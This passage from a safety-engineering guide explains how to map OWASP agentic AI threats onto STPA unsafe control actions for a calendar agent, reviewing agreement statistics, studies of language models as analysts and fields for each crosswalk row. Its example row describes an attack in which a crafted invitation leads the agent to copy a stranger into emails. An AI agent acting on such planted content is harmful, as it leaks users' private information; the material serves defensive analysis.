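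The figures are also imprecise for a small grid. For the 24 cells above, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of roughly 0.15 to 0.85, which is consistent with anything from poor to very good agreement. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends checking a model's mappings on a sample of, for example, 20 to 30 controls that covers every category in both frameworks. It treats this as enough for a reliable kappa, which seems optimistic.

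The six disputed cells are more useful than the score. If A linked T5 to U3 and B didn't, they may have read OWASP's definition of a cascading hallucination differently, and a written rule would settle it. If they disagree about T10 and U1, one of them may not know that the agent sends some emails without asking. Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a representative sample first and having other experts review it, so that such problems come up before anyone fills in the whole table. They also ask mappers to report any ambiguity in the source documents, which here would mean telling OWASP that T7 has two incompatible definitions.

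High agreement between analysts doesn't make the links correct. If the analysts worked only from OWASP's scenarios, both would leave U4's column empty, and kappa would count those empty cells as agreement.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in a grid in minutes, and two studies give some idea of the quality to expect. The earlier one, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, March 2025), used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. The researchers gave the model a diagram of an aircraft's wheel braking system and lists of losses and hazards, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

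The score for scenarios looks too high. The lists included hazards from systems other than the aircraft's brakes, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters accepted all 22, although the study counts a scenario as incorrect if it has nothing to do with the system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these scenarios by saying that STPA allows a scenario to lead to a hazard without an unsafe action. They are right about STPA, but that doesn't make hazards from other systems relevant to the brakes.

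Their other test is closer to making a crosswalk. They took 75 hazard-loss pairs from five examples in Leveson and Thomas's handbook and asked the model whether to link each pair. The model matched the handbook on 66 pairs, and all nine errors were extra links. For the military aviation example, it linked all 21 pairs, 19 of which are linked in the handbook, so the accuracy was 90%. Kappa, which the study doesn't report, is 0, because linking every pair without reading it would give the same result. For the radiation therapy example, the accuracy was 75% and kappa works out at 0.5, the same as for A and B.

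At least one of the extra links was justified. In the radiation therapy example, the handbook doesn't link unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury of "a patient or nonpatient", and Raeisdanaei and colleagues reasonably argue that it should. A model that links too freely can therefore help experts find links they have missed, if somebody reviews every suggestion. Without that review, the table fills up with tenuous links that make the crosswalk useless. The handbook is public, so its answers may have been in the model's training data.

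*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Software listed every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model had to describe an unsafe action for each one or explain why none applied. The counts differed widely between models, with GPT-4o averaging 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaging 183. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar numbers, so a team that ran one model several times could mistake its consistency for accuracy. No safety engineers checked the results, so the counts don't show which model was better.

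Even measuring agreement between models was difficult. When the tool compared items by their identifiers, it reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controllers. A later version matched two items if they shared at least 40% of their distinct words, ignoring common words. When a separate language model compared items by meaning, match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of item.

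Word matching can also produce false matches. The calendar agent's U3 is "the agent does not call `send_email` after an update", and U4 is "the agent calls `send_email` before the update is final". After common words such as "not", "after" and "before" are removed, the two share three of six distinct words. The rule could match a missing email with an early one, although they need different fixes.

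The study also used GPT-4o to judge whether analyses covered a set of principles, and compared its 270 verdicts with those of a keyword search. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.39, which the study calls moderate but which counts as fair on a widely used scale. Neither method had been checked against human experts, so the figure doesn't show which was right. Neither study measures how often human analysts agree with one another, which a team would need to know to fairly judge a model for disagreeing with them.

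Detailed instructions seemed to help. In a test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or omitted types of unsafe action, adding 21 specific rules raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so an independent test might find a smaller effect.

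This suggests that software should create every cell of a crosswalk, and a model should then draft either a scenario or a reason for leaving the cell empty. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that models sometimes invent plausible categories, but software can reject codes that don't exist, such as T18. People should then review every proposed link and a sample of the empty cells. They also need to see which cells the model failed to complete. In the July study, one model gave incomplete answers for eight combinations, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The tool also logged the failures, but someone who read only the finished table could mistake those entries for safety judgements.

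### What each row needs

A crosswalk row has to make sense to somebody who wasn't there when the team wrote it. The table extends the scenario record described earlier with the details needed for maintenance, using the link from T2 to U1 as an example.

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Row number | R1 | Nobody can refer to the row after its wording changes |
| Threat entry and catalogue version | T2 Tool Misuse, OWASP agentic taxonomy 1.1 | The code comes to mean another threat |
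| Unsafe action, hazard and loss, with the version of the analysis | U1, H1, L1, version 3 | The link stays in place after someone redefines U1 |
| Link type | Causes an unsafe action | The team can't tell what a fix must do |
| Scenario | An invitation gives a stranger's address as that of the user's assistant, so the agent copies the stranger in | Nobody can check or dispute the link |
| Agent version and assumptions | Version 2, reads outsiders' invitations | The row outlives the agent it describes |
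| Safeguards | Privacy rule on `send_email` | Someone removes the rule without reopening the row |
| Status | Linked | An empty cell could mean "no link" or "not checked" |
| Evidence | Reasoned, not tested | Readers take a plausible story for a demonstrated attack |
| Author, reviewer and date | Two names, 4 December 2026 | Nobody knows whom to ask |
| Reasons to review | New taxonomy edition, new tool, change to the privacy rule | The row goes out of date unnoticed |

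The team should write "none" in any field with nothing to record, so that a later reader doesn't think somebody forgot it. For example, the appointment disclosure has no threat entry, and the stolen token has no unsafe action.

Existing formats cover parts of this list. AIVSS's reporting format requires the system's name, the date and the assessor, but makes the system's version optional. A crosswalk should require the version, because adding a tool or long-term memory to the system can change the links. Crosswalker, a software project for managing mappings, points to the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), which has fields for a mapping's origin, author and confidence. SSSOM can also record that two items do not match, which is useful for cells that the team has examined and left empty.

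If a model drafted the row, the author field should include the model's version and either the prompt or a reference to it. If the team copied the link from a published crosswalk, the evidence field should name that crosswalk and its version. Anyone who later finds a mistake in the source can then look up every row that depends on it.
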